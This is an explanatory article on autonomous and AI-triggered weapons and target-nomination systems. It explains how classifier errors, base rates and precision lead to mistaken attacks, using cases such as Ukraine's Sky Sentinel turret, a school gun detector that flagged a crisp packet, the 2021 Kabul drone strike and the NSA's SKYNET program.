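# Automatic weapons that fire on detected threat patterns: classifier errors, their costs and proposed oversight

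## Weapons that fire when a detector is triggered

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Weapons that fit this definition predate the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). They include landmines and the automatic guns that warships have carried for more than forty years to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer weapons differ mainly in what can trigger them. A gun that uses cameras and machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote) can respond to the appearance of a drone or the outline of a person.

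Much of the demand for these weapons comes from the need to shoot down cheap drones. Russia launched 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, an article from UNITED24 Media, which is affiliated with the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. No army has enough missiles to use one on each drone, so armies want guns that can find and follow targets with little human help.

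Such guns can also fire at the wrong thing. In *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines them as weapons in which sensor readings and a generalized "target profile" trigger the strike, so the user neither chooses the specific target nor knows exactly when and where the force will fall. Whoever switches the weapon on in effect approves a description, and anyone who fits it is in danger.

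### From sensor to shot

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, sets out the common mechanism in *Targeting people* (2019). Sensors acquire data, algorithms classify the data against profiles that someone encoded in advance, and actuators apply force, with no human evaluation of the data in between. To find out where a mistake came from, it helps to cut the process into five steps:

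1. Sense. A device measures something, such as pressure, heat, light or radar reflections.
2. Detect. The system separates a possible object from the background, for instance a moving speck from a bank of cloud.
3. Classify. A classifier, which is software that assigns an input to a category such as "hostile" or "not hostile", measures how well the object matches a threat pattern. The threat pattern is the combination of measured features that the system treats as a sign of a hostile person, object or act. The result is usually a score.
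4. Compare. The system checks the score against a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm or fires.
5. Fire. The gun, charge or missile goes off, either at once or after a person approves.

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) uses the term "target profile" for the "set of conditions under which such a system will apply force". Every weapon of this kind needs a target profile to work, and the profile covers both the threat pattern and the threshold.

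Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a rotating mount. Radar first locates an object in the air, and a camera system picks it up. The software then has to tell a bird from a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone on which Russia based much of its attack fleet. If the software classifies the object as a threat, it tracks the object, calculates its speed and trajectory, allows for the wind and works out how far ahead of the drone the gun must point, according to UNITED24 Media. Most of this work is aiming, and an aiming error means a missed drone and stray bullets. A classification error is worse because the gun then fires accurately at a harmless object, which better ballistics cannot prevent.

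### Four outcomes

Every case that the classifier handles ends in one of four ways:

| | System labels it hostile | System labels it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Hit | Miss (false negative) |
| Harmless person or object | False positive | Correct rejection |

"Hit" here means a correct label. The bullets may still go wide.

Three ratios come out of the table, and much of the argument about these weapons turns on keeping them apart:

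- base rate = (hits + misses) ÷ all cases, or the share of real threats among everything the system examines
- false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + correct rejections), or the share of all harmless cases that the system labels hostile
- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false positives), or the share of cases labelled hostile that really are hostile

The false positive rate is the chance that the system will flag a harmless passer-by, which matters to a farmer walking past a sensor. A gunner who has just heard an alarm needs to know the precision, which is the chance that the alarm is real. The two can differ enormously, so a supplier who quotes only the false positive rate has not given the gunner enough information to judge the alarm.

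A false positive can cause physical harm only if a person or machine acts on it. A mistaken attack is the use of force on a person or object wrongly identified as a lawful target. Two common causes are distribution shift and automation bias. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build and test a classifier and the data it processes in use, as when a system tested over desert is used over a city. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

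### What sets the weapon off

The landmine is the simplest case. Its sensor is a pressure plate, and a spring or fuse detects, classifies and compares in a single step. The whole threat pattern may be a weight of more than a few kilograms, an example from Article 36's podcast episode *Target profiles and labels*. A soldier, a farmer or a child would set off such a mine. Raising the threshold so that only vehicles trigger it spares people on foot, but a loaded bus would still set it off. The mine measures only weight, which does not indicate hostility at any threshold.

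The American Phalanx, a six-ton shipboard weapon with a 20 mm cannon, could already detect, evaluate, track and engage targets automatically when it entered production in 1978, and hundreds of ships from more than 20 countries now carry it, UNITED24 Media reported. The motion of an incoming object triggers it. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, also uses radar to detect an object, then uses the object's direction and speed to determine whether to engage, according to *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons. Patriot, the American air-defence missile system that shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, is another weapon of this kind.

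Speed and course make a fairly good threat pattern at sea, where few harmless things fly at a warship as fast as a missile does. The classifier's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the setting. Sari makes the related point in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) that machine learning is moving autonomous targeting out of environments where civilians are mostly absent, towards more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

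Birds and Ukraine's own interceptor drones also fly over Kyiv, so identifying a target there depends more on the camera image. Farrell (2026) reported in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* that Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, said on national television that AI "has eliminated human error". That may be fair with respect to a gunner's shaky aim, but it leaves out the errors that the software itself can make, and Ihnat gave no rate for those.

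A weapon aimed only at machines can still endanger people. Kyiv's turrets stand close to bridges and utilities, and air force reserve officer Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told NV for *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that falling wreckage and blast fragments can strike homes. City officials have warned residents to keep away from windows when the guns are firing. Correct shots create this danger, so counting false positives would not measure it.

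Sentry guns react to people. By 2010 South Korea was deploying armed robots along its border with the North, with heat and motion detectors to spot possible intruders. Israel has mounted remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence. In both places the cue is only a warm body moving where no one is supposed to be. A lost hiker or someone looking for scrap metal looks much the same to a heat sensor as an infiltrator. The builders of these guns seem to have accepted this, because neither country's system, as publicly described, lets the detector fire the gun. In South Korea, the detector alerts a command centre, where an operator judges the threat through the robot's audio or video link and can then order it to fire its gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher.

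### What the person does

Weapons with the same sensor and gun can work very differently, depending on a person's role in the decision to fire. Writers on the subject usually distinguish three levels of human control. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each shot. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can fire without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", a person only switches the weapon on. A landmine is always at this third level, and so is a drone that chooses and attacks targets after losing its radio link.

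*Warfare* treats the difference between supervising a weapon and merely switching it on as one of degree. It gives the example of a sentry gun set to engage anything that moves within an area. The commander who turned it on can also turn it off, but doesn't control each shot. The entry puts Phalanx and Iron Dome in the same group because, although both may allow for human control, no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine.

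Ihnat said the Ukrainian turret can reach about one kilometre or slightly more, Ayobami (2026) reported in *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*. A drone flying straight at the gun covers a kilometre in 18 seconds at 200 km/h, and in 4.5 seconds at 800 km/h, the top speed UNITED24 Media gave for the turret's targets. Radar may let the crew examine the track earlier, but once the drone is in range, a supervisor has only those seconds to notice a problem, make a judgment and act.

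The US Department of Defense definition, quoted in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood consider this too broad for most purposes, since it covers missile interceptors and even landmines, and they would use it as a base to which lawyers and engineers add detail. They also address a problem that matters for the study of errors: a definition based on what a weapon can do might exclude a broken one, and a rule based on that definition would then stop applying when the weapon malfunctions. Their own version therefore covers machines that would select and engage targets "if properly functioning".

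Allen Control Systems sells its Bullfrog turret as an autonomous weapon, but as currently used it does not meet the Pentagon's definition of one. The US Marine Corps chose the turret in July 2026 for its light air-defence vehicles, and the US Army and Navy already use it. It automatically detects and tracks drones and aims a machine gun at them, as Sampson (2026) described in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*. But an operator has to approve the shot, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), which gives a range of 800 metres and a rate of fire of up to 850 rounds a minute.

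Bullfrog already automates every step before human approval, so removing that approval would make it an autonomous weapon without any new sensor or classifier. The approval also matters because the company's own footage shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no sign of software that would prevent it from targeting people, though a promotional video is weak evidence of what safeguards the delivered version has.

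Ukraine fields at least two kinds of AI-aimed turret, and the human role is much clearer in one than in the other. In May 2026 its defence ministry announced a frontline turret that more than ten units already had, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026). The turret finds a drone, tracks it and calculates its path. As with Bullfrog, the operator then approves each shot, in this case with one push of a button.

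It is less clear whether a person fires Sky Sentinel, the turret that Ukraine was using against jet drones in October 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced twelve installations on October 4, and a day later the air force said that such turrets had shot down jet drones, including the large and fast Geran-5. UNITED24 Media wrote that month that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret handles aiming and ballistics, which leaves unclear whether the operator or the turret fires the shot. The outlet's 2025 article *AI powered turret that hunts Russian drones* said that once anything flying enters the turret's zone, the system takes care of the rest, but then explained this to mean that no soldier has to aim by hand. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a summary of a study that recommends buying similar weapons, says the turret detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously.

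These descriptions suggest that the weapon can fire under supervision without a person approving each shot, but they do not prove that crews use it that way over Kyiv. "Autonomous" is a selling point in this market, and writers use the word for automatic aiming as readily as for automatic firing.

### Systems that only propose targets

A target-nomination system is software that proposes targets, which people then decide whether to attack. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to list suspected militants. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program, did similar work by scoring people from their phone records. Neither system controls a weapon. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* accordingly lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons.

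Once the software has labelled a target, a turret's supervisor has seconds before the attack and sees mostly what the turret's sensors supply, while an officer with a list of names may have hours or days and can look for information the software never had. Officers may not use that time, however. Guyot and Moyes of Article 36 do not consider the human decision sufficient protection. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), they call on states to stop basing target recommendations on such systems until international rules are in place.

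The errors of nomination systems are still evidence about autonomous weapons, because the first four steps are the same. Software takes in data, picks out a case, scores it against a pattern and compares the score with a threshold. It labels a harmless person hostile if their data fit the pattern. Nomination systems also tend to leave records, because they produce a list that analysts can sample and check. Weapons that fire on their own may leave much less. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that systems working with little or no data link may produce no operator logs or video, so investigators struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible.

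The comparison is limited because an error rate for labels is not a rate of mistaken attacks. Reviewers may catch some of the errors, and the army may never act on others. An error rate measured on phone records also can't be used to estimate how often the detector on a gun in Kyiv misclassifies a gull as a drone, because the two systems classify different kinds of data.

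## How sensor data become the label "hostile"

Radars measure echoes, cameras measure light, and phone networks record which handset called which, but no sensor measures hostility. Under the law of armed conflict, who may be attacked depends on other facts. Members of the enemy's armed forces are lawful targets because of their status, unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which depends on their conduct and often on their intent. In cases of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian.

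A classifier works with stand-ins, such as high speed, a rifle or frequent calls to a known militant, which sensors can measure and which tend to go with being a lawful target. How well a stand-in works depends on how many harmless people and objects share it, and on who decided which past examples to call hostile.

### Speed, course and radar return

A radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. An echo that returns after 40 microseconds has travelled 12 km at the speed of light, so the object is 6 km away. The change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching, and the echo's strength gives a rough idea of its size. Software can also join successive echoes into a track to work out the object's course and how close it will pass.

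Engineers have usually written the rules for such weapons themselves, using test firings and recorded flights of known missiles and aircraft. A simplified rule for a ship's gun might flag as hostile anything that flies faster than 200 metres per second and will pass within 500 metres. Because the rule tests only speed and path, an airliner cruising over the ship at 250 metres per second would satisfy it if the software measured only horizontal distance. Adding height to the rule excludes the airliner, which is about 10 km up, but not a friendly jet returning low to its carrier. Military aircraft therefore carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge. A correct answer identifies a friend, but silence could come from an enemy, a civilian aircraft or an ally with a broken transponder.

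Slow targets are harder to classify. A Shahed-type drone flies at about the speed of a light propeller aircraft, and Ukraine has sent up crews in such aircraft to hunt drones. A small drone and a large bird can return radar echoes of similar strength, but engineers can train software to tell them apart by the flicker that spinning propellers or beating wings add to the echo. The training labels are fairly reliable because testers know which drone they flew and can watch the birds.

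Another advantage of physical signatures is that they are closely tied to hostility. A missile on course for a ship is almost certainly attacking it, whereas a rifle in someone's hands is much weaker evidence of hostility.

### Weapons, uniforms and vehicles

A camera produces a grid of brightness and colour values. To build a detector, engineers collect thousands of images, and people mark the guns, uniforms or tanks in them. Training then adjusts the software until its scores agree with the marks. Because the marks record only what someone could see in a picture, the software learns to detect things that look like guns. It has no information about who owns the gun or what the owner means to do with it.

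Engineers often can't say which details drive a classifier's score. The ICRC's *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a blog post that does not state the organisation's official position, describes a system that Google trained on people's drawings of shoes. Most people drew flat shoes, and the system then rejected high heels. That mistake is easy to spot, but the post argues that in targeting, nobody would know which minorities the software had wrongly classed as legitimate targets.

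A uniform indicates status better than a gun does, since armies issue uniforms partly to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But many fighters don't wear one, and a detector that relies on uniforms would also pick out army medics, whom the law protects. Camouflage jackets are also ordinary workwear in many countries. Both sides may drive the same vehicles. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so a detector that recognises a T-72 perfectly still needs another way to tell whose it is.

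### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, software that searches the school district's camera footage for guns, raised an alert. The system does not control weapons, but police may send armed officers in response to its alerts.

Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, The Baltimore Banner reported. He was holding the packet tilted, near hip or pocket level, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the packet's reflective surface also contributed. The software therefore treated something like a shiny object at a gun-like angle as evidence of a gun, which is itself only indirect evidence of an attacker.

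Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first, judged that it showed a gun and forwarded it to the school district within seconds. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Four pupils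 sued in November 2026. In their complaint, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), they say that eight officers came and handcuffed all four of them.

The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The inspector general found that enlarging the picture on a phone could cause a user to miss the message. Human review therefore failed in two ways. Omnilert's staff, like the software, judged only whether the picture looked like a gun, and they made the same mistake. The district's reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, but the police received the original alert without their correction.

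Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to police, according to Matthews. If both figures describe the same stream of detections, fewer than one in 2,500 initial flags required a call to police. This doesn't measure the detector's error rate, because some of the flagged objects were replica guns, which a system that looks for gun shapes should find. According to the lawsuit, the software gave Allen's crisp packet a 90% probability of being a firearm. Even an accurate score of that kind would not measure the probability that anyone was in danger.

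TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that a school had switched off another company's detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

### Movements, meetings and phone calls

Behavioural patterns draw on days or months of records, such as where a phone has been, whom its owner calls and which houses a car visits. SKYNET, for example, scored people from their phone records. The examples of "hostile" behaviour come from a list of people whom an intelligence service already believes to be militants. The list contains only the militants the service has found, plus any harmless people it has included by mistake. A classifier trained on the list detects people whose records resemble those of the people on it.

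Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional man, Christo, through a system of this kind. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, writes that advanced militaries already use the technology in the story. An algorithm rates how likely Christo is to belong to the opposing army and gives him 7 out of 10. The military treats anyone who scores 7 or more as a member. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have tracked him near one of its major bases three times. A man with a brother in that army and a job near the base could easily have the same record.

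An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind a score, skips some of it and confirms the score. A drone's software then labels four people loading crates onto trucks as "military-aged males", based on their size and gait. The label describes only age and sex, although it sounds like a military category.

### Signature strikes

The United States killed people based on their behaviour long before systems like Christo's existed. In a signature strike, the attackers choose targets whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants, without knowing who they are. The CIA used such strikes in north-west Pakistan, with people watching the video and making the decisions. The United States carried out about 430 drone strikes of all kinds there between 2004 and 2018.

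The US government never published the criteria, but the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller collected the reported ones in a 2013 article. Some described conduct that can make a person a lawful target, such as handling explosives or transporting weapons. Others were far looser, including being a man of military age in an area of known militant activity, or associating with militants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials had complained to the White House that the CIA's standards were too lax. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb makers or farmers.

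On March 17, 2011, missiles hit a large gathering at Datta Khel in North Waziristan and killed about 40 people. An American official said the dead were heavily armed men who had behaved like militants. Survivors and Pakistani officials said tribal elders had met to settle a dispute over a chromite mine, with a few Taliban members present. Much of what a drone could film would fit either account, because men in the region often carry rifles to such meetings.

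Officials told the New York Times in 2012 that President Barack Obama's administration in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. The administration denied this in 2016. It estimated that its strikes outside war zones had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants from 2009 to 2015, and acknowledged that outside organisations' estimates ranged from about 200 to about 900. These estimates combine strikes on named people with signature strikes, which target people by their pattern of behaviour, so they do not give an error rate for the patterns.

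If officials described the counting method accurately in 2012, it would also have hidden errors in the patterns. A harmless man killed because he fitted a pattern would have been recorded as a militant. Anyone who later tested the pattern against those records would count him as a correct identification, and anyone who used them to train a classifier would be training it on a false label.

### A farmer, a surrendering fighter and a journalist

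A gun detector is correct when it flags a farmer carrying a rifle to guard his animals, but the rifle does not make him hostile. Suppose that 100 men with rifles cross a valley in a week, that 30 are fighters and 70 are farmers, and that they all look the same on camera. Because their measurements are identical, a classifier must give them all the same score, at best 0.3, the true share of fighters. A weapon that relies on this score will fire on all 100 or on none, depending on its threshold. To tell the groups apart, the classifier would need a measurement that differs between them, such as where the men went afterwards, rather than more pictures of rifles.

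Wrong labels in the test data can hide a classifier's errors. If the people preparing the data had marked all 100 men as militants, a classifier that flagged everyone would score 100% in the test, even though its real precision was 30%. To discover this, testers would need an independent record of which men were militants. According to the ICRC post, clear information about whether casualties were legitimate targets is rare in armed conflict.

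When a fighter surrenders, the stand-ins may all be correct but out of date. He belongs to the enemy's forces, he may still be in uniform, and months of phone records connect him to his unit. Only his conduct in the last half-minute has changed, and a score built from phone records will not register it. A camera might pick up raised hands or a white cloth if the gesture is in view and the engineers found enough examples of surrender to train the software. A wounded man lying still, whom the law also protects, can look much like a man lying down to shoot.

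A journalist who covers militants calls them, travels to meet them and may switch off a phone to protect them. Most of this would have raised Christo's score too. The law treats the journalist as a civilian. The journalist differs from a militant courier in the purpose of the meetings, which phone records do not contain. Longer surveillance could make the error worse, since every interview adds another contact.

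Combining several kinds of data would help in some of these cases. A camera could show the journalist's press vest, and a few days of watching might show the farmer going home to his fields. These are good reasons to collect more data, but the data will help only if whoever interprets them gives the innocent explanation a fair chance.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, American forces in Kabul had several kinds of data and eight hours of observation, and people judged whether these matched a threat pattern. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the city's airport. The commander of U.S. Central Command (2021) later said that more than 60 intelligence reports in 36 hours had pointed to further attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly in those reports.

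At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the military had linked to ISIS-K. Drones followed the car for the rest of the day. At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit it in a courtyard about 3 km from the airport and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One of the dead was the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group.

Khan's *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of a Central Command investigation that record how analysts interpreted what they saw. Khan had earlier described Ahmadi's arrival home in an interview on Yellowstone Public Radio (2022). The table compares the analysts' interpretations with what reporters and the military later established.

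| What the analysts saw | How they interpreted it | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at a suspect compound | A visit to an ISIS-K safe house | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| People carefully loaded packages and other items into the car | Explosives | His errands included carrying the laptop and canisters of water |
| The car took an "erratic route" with many stops | An attempt to avoid cameras before an attack | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
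| Someone shut the gate behind the car, and someone ran in the courtyard | Accomplices at a staging point | He had come home, and children were running to greet him |
| A large fireball followed the missile's impact | Proof of a bomb in the car | A propane tank behind the car had most likely ignited |

An observation supports a suspicion only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

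likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the person is hostile ÷ probability of the observation if the person is harmless

People lift heavy containers carefully whether they hold explosives or water, so careful loading has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1 still have a combined ratio of 1, but the analysts took each new one as further confirmation.

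The car's model was also poor evidence, because white Corollas are very common in Kabul and the description fitted many drivers. The description may still have been accurate. Militants fired rockets at the airport the next day, and Khan reported that journalists identified the militants' vehicle as a white Toyota. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, who led a later review, told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence. Janes reported that he thought the failure probably came in connecting the intelligence to that particular house and car.

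The pattern was only partly at fault. In findings summarised in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), Said blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. Central Command's commander had said that the strike was not rushed, but Said thought the short timeline made it hard to do the analysis needed to catch such a mistake, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* noted.

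A classifier built to look for a white Corolla, a stop at a suspect compound, heavy packages and a roundabout route would also have given Ahmadi a high score, because it would have had the same ambiguous evidence as the analysts. Replacing them with software would have removed some of their bias, since software would not have been afraid after the airport bombing and might have weighed later observations more evenly.

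Said suggested putting a "red team" in the strike cell, someone whose job is to challenge the others' interpretation. That person could point out that the activity on the screen might be "very benign", he said in Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), and could have asked why a bomber would spend the day giving people lifts. A classifier can recognise innocent behaviour only if its designers gave it correctly labelled examples of people like Ahmadi and measurements that distinguish them from bombers.

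## Why most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if its designers had good measurements and correctly labelled examples, so that it rarely makes a mistake. Harmless people usually outnumber attackers by thousands to one, so the small share of them that it mistakes for attackers can be larger than the total number of real attackers.

### A city of one million

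Suppose a detector examines everyone once in a city of 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are attackers. It catches 99% of the attackers, or 99 people, and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless people, or 9,999. Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, a precision of just under 1%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, does the same sum for any set of numbers. Besides the base rate and the false positive rate, it needs the detection rate, which is the share of real threats that the system flags:

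precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

For the city, this is (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.0001 × 0.99) + (0.9999 × 0.01)], or 0.0098.

The rule is simpler when stated in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given resident is an attacker are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio used above for the Kabul strike, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Here that ratio is 99, so the odds become 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. An alarm from this detector is strong evidence, much stronger than the sight of someone loading heavy packages into a car, but the person is still probably innocent because the starting odds were so low.

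Catching all 100 attackers would raise the detector's precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. As a rule of thumb, if a detector catches nearly every attacker, most of its alarms are correct only when its false positive rate is below the base rate.

People find this hard to see. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) quotes a well-known medical example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. People tend to ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake researchers have measured among medical students and staff. Whole numbers make the mistake easier to avoid. For each sick person who tests positive, about 50 healthy people do too.

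Researchers add to the confusion by using "false alarm rate" for several different ratios, as Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Some mean the false positive rate, and others mean the share of alarms that are false. For the detector in the city, the first is 1% and the second is 99%.

Erbacher, who works at the US Army Research Laboratory, also objects to "accuracy", the share of all cases that a system labels correctly, because harmless cases dominate the total. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate in the city, better than the working one. Test data can also make a detector look better than it would be in use. In one data set that Erbacher cites, 40% of the cases were real attacks. On data like that, the city's detector would have a precision of 98.5%, compared with 1% in the city, even though its error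 rates were the same.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The best public example of this arithmetic in military intelligence is SKYNET, the National Security Agency's (NSA's) program to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides dated June 5, 2012, describes an experiment. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and the news site The Intercept (2015) published them.

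The team computed 80 features of how each phone moved and communicated. It had seven phones that it believed belonged to couriers, and it drew 100,000 other Pakistani phones at random and assumed that their owners were harmless. It trained the software on six of these seven phones, along with phones from the random sample, and checked whether the software could pick out the seventh. It repeated the test until each of the seven had been left out once.

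The first method averaged the known couriers' features and scored other phones by how close they were to that average. At a threshold where it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones, or 43% when the team used only the features labelled "outgoing". With the same outgoing features and the same miss rate, a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, wrongly flagged only 0.18% of the random phones.

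The team then added training examples. It searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000. Nobody had confirmed that the added numbers belonged to couriers, so some of these training labels may have been wrong.

The NSA scanned about 55 million phones. A false alarm rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives the 99,000 figure. The precision depends on the number of real couriers, which isn't in the slides, so the table uses both 100 and 1,000. The higher number seems too high for people trusted to carry messages for leaders in hiding.

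| False alarm rate | Real couriers | Couriers flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05%, or 1 in 1,981 |
| 0.18% | 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5%, or 1 in 199 |
| 0.008% | 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1%, or 1 in 89 |
| 0.008% | 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10%, or 1 in 10 |

Even in the best case, nine alarms in ten would be false, but the software could still help an analyst decide which records to read next. If 100 of 55 million phones belong to couriers, a phone picked at random has a 1 in 550,000 chance of being a courier's. An alarm at the lower false alarm rate raises that chance to 1 in 89. A weapon that fired on the same alarms would attack 88 harmless people for each courier.

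### What seven phones can show

The false alarm rate was measured on 100,000 phones, but the miss rate was measured on seven. Half of seven is not a whole number, so suppose the software found three. The 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would then run from roughly 10% to 82%. If the true rate were 10%, the software would still find three or more of the seven about one time in 40, and if it were 82%, the software would find three or fewer about as often.

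That uncertainty matters a good deal to someone hoping to catch couriers, but less to the harmless people on the list. With 100 couriers and 4,400 false alarms, most alarms are false whether the detection rate is 10% (a precision of 0.2%) or 82% (a precision of 1.8%).

The calculation also treats the seven phones as a random sample of couriers' phones, but they were only the ones the NSA had already found. The test doesn't show how often the software would catch a courier who stayed hidden because he used his phone differently.

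The NSA team also checked the 500 highest-scoring phones out of the 55 million and found that 21 were already under surveillance, compared with the 0.64 expected by chance. Six of them were in the top 100, 46 times the number expected by chance. The team took this as a sign that it was "on the right track", and it is fair evidence that the scores were far from random. But an agency watches people for many reasons. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency, and one entry read only "Sikh Extremist". The slides contain very little evidence about the other 479 phones, which may have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers.

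### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone among those that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, so his calls and travel could easily resemble a courier's. The slide names his employer and also labels him a member of al-Qaeda. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied this.

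Zaidan was already in the US government's database of suspected terrorists before SKYNET scored him. The NSA team presented his high score as a success. If he was just a journalist, as he said, the score seemed to confirm a false label. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, pointed out that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, became SKYNET's best-known critic after Ars Technica asked him about the slides in 2016. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported his objection that there were very few known terrorists for training and testing the model. He added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the software on the same records it used for training. The slides show that the team avoided this problem,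 at least for the seven phones, by holding each one out in turn. Ball's comments to SC Magazine were more measured and sounder. He called the random forest a good algorithm but considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

The main reply to the critics is that no published document shows a SKYNET score leading directly to a strike. A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), lists the courier models among many other tools, such as searches for people who keep swapping handsets. It describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the resulting travel reports and decides which deserve attention.

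Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, arguing that SKYNET's score had put him on its "Kill List" of people it might target. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in 2018 (*Zaidan v. Trump*). She considered a connection between the SKYNET list and the Kill List possible but speculative, and noted that he hadn't alleged that the United States had attacked or targeted even one person on the SKYNET list. She ruled on what Zaidan had alleged, before either side had to produce evidence, so the dismissal doesn't show that no connection existed.

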